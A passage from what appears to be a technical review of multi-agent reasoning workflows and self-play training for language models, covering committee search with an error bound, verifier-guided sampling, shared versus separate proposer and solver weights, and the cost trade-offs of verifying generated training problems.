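Reflection helped on all three tests when the model answered directly. Letting the model reason first gave a similar gain on two of them and a much larger one on programming. Adding Reflection to the reasoning model lowered its programming score from 95.7% to 91.5%. Li and colleagues tried only one workflow per test with the reasoning model. The workflows they used on the other two tests lowered its score by 1.4 points on arithmetic and raised it by 1.5 points on science.

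On the science questions, with direct answers, a debate between equals came within 1.5 points of Reflection but had a much higher average cost, and some debates used about 70,000 tokens. A workflow in which one agent had to argue against the other's answer scored lower than using no workflow on all three tests.

Li and colleagues also tried three models in each role, changing one role at a time. Scores ranged from 79.3% to 92.1% for the reviser but differed by less than 1.5 points for the planner and for the role that combines answers. The comparison is rough because each role had a different test, but it suggests that a developer with one strong model would gain more by using it as the reviser than as the planner.

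### Checking steps and choosing among candidates

Most of these workflows review a complete answer. In 2023, Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced Cumulative Reasoning, an early workflow that checks each step instead. Its "proposer" suggests the next step of a solution, not a new problem. A verifier checks the step, and the system adds accepted steps to a list of established statements. A "reporter" decides when the list is sufficient and gives the answer. One model can play all three roles under different prompts, so the workflow changes the instructions and the amount of computation but not necessarily the weights.

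Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) analyse a more general version, which they call committee search, in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. At each step the system samples several candidates, critics remove those they rate as bad, and a comparator judges the rest in pairs. The candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the next step.

Sampling more candidates makes it likelier that a good one is among them, but doesn't help the system recognize it. If at least one candidate is good, the chance of choosing a bad one is at most

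k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²)

Here k is the number of candidates, m the number of critic calls on each, and r the number of comparisons per pair. A critic rejects a bad candidate with probability β, and the comparator prefers a good candidate to a bad one with probability 1/2 + σ. If β and σ are both zero, increasing m or r does not help, and increasing k only loosens the bound.

The check can be weak if it is repeated. If the comparator is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent comparisons is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But the theorem requires the comparator to do better than chance on every pair of a good and a bad candidate, and the repeated judgements to be independent. If the comparator usually makes the same misreading, repetition reinforces it, as with voting.

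The main experiment chose among finished solutions rather than individual steps. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of 500 real software-repair tasks in one attempt. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and the system solved 76.4% by using the critics and comparators to choose among them. Of the tasks it still failed, 89% had no correct attempt among the eight, so better checking could not have solved them. Doubling the attempts to sixteen increased the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

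With one comparison per pair, the system solved 75.5% of the tasks at $0.97 per task. Three comparisons raised this to 76.2% at $1.10, and further ones added little, as one would expect if the comparator repeats its mistakes. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 76.4% at $1.05 per task. The settings differed, but judging by these figures, a small model with good selection may cost about as much as a larger model without it.

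In another test, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the same attempts by Qwen3.6-27B and changed only the comparator's information, giving it access to the project's code. The comparator's margin over chance, σ, rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. A verifier can therefore become more useful without any change in the solver's attempts.

Unlike checking at the end, checking during the search can limit the system to exploring solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. This can happen if the system always follows the highest-scoring step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts each proposed step with a probability that rises with its score. It builds several complete solutions this way and chooses the final answer by a vote among them. The paper reports higher average accuracy than the standard methods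 it compared, including searches that keep only the top-scoring steps.

### Shared or separate weights for proposer and solver

The same question arises in training. Absolute Zero trains one model as both proposer and solver, while R-Zero trains two models (*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, 2026). The most direct comparison, in *Tool-R0* (2026), favours two models. Its proposer invents user requests, and its solver learns to answer them by calling software tools. Using one set of weights for both roles lowered the result by 17.42 percentage points, although the shared model still improved on its starting point.

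The researchers attribute this to the two roles pushing the same weights in conflicting directions, since the proposer needs to explore many kinds of request while the solver needs to produce exact calls. R-Zero's answer keys were also less accurate when one model played both roles. However, two models have twice as many weights to store and train as one, so neither comparison was at equal cost.

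*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* takes the opposite view that shared weights let each role learn from the other. Whether sharing helps may depend on how similar the roles are. In that system, both the proposer and the solver must write correct mathematical forms and code, whereas inventing a request and calling a tool are quite different skills. Bailey and colleagues note that their theorem-proving roles could also share weights, but did not try it.

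Shared weights may also make a model's output less varied. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) repeated Absolute Zero's training with a 3-billion-parameter model and found that its word choices narrowed faster when they trained the proposer role as well as the solver. They suspect that updates from two roles put twice the pressure on the same weights, but they did not test separate models.

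Leaving the proposer untrained saves computation, but it lowered performance in four studies. The drop was 1.4 points when Zhao and colleagues tried this in Absolute Zero, and 1.97 points in *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), which trains a proposer, a solver and a judge. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also reports a consistent drop. In *Spatial-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about space in images, the drop was 1.16 points with the same number of solver updates. This is the fairest of these comparisons, but the full method still uses extra computation to train the proposer.

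*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* avoids that expense. It generates and alters many problems and selects those at the edge of the solver's ability. This doesn't change the proposer's weights, so the proposer can be a commercial model that the developer cannot train. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of an open model improved the solver further.

### Checked and unchecked problems at equal cost

There seem to be no tests that compare problem writing with and without a verifier using equal computation. *Agentic Proposing* compared its full loop with one-pass writing but did not hold computation fixed. The filter that Pu and colleagues tested only ran short programs, so it used almost no computation, whereas a committee of large models would use much more.

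Suppose that checking a draft costs four times as much as writing it. A budget that covers 1,000 unchecked drafts would then cover writing and checking 200. If 40% of drafts are valid and the verifier accepts 90% of valid problems and 20% of invalid ones, the checked set contains 96 problems, 72 of them valid. The unchecked set contains 400 valid problems and 600 invalid ones. Seegmiller and colleagues found that training on a larger but less accurate set can produce a better solver, so the unchecked set might be the better choice here.

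But reinforcement learning often takes eight or more attempts at each problem, which may cost far more than writing the problem. If the developer has the budget to train on only 96 problems, the checked set contains 72 valid ones, while a random selection of 96 unchecked drafts contains about 38. A fair test would have to count the cost of writing, checking and training, including the money spent on drafts that the verifier rejects.
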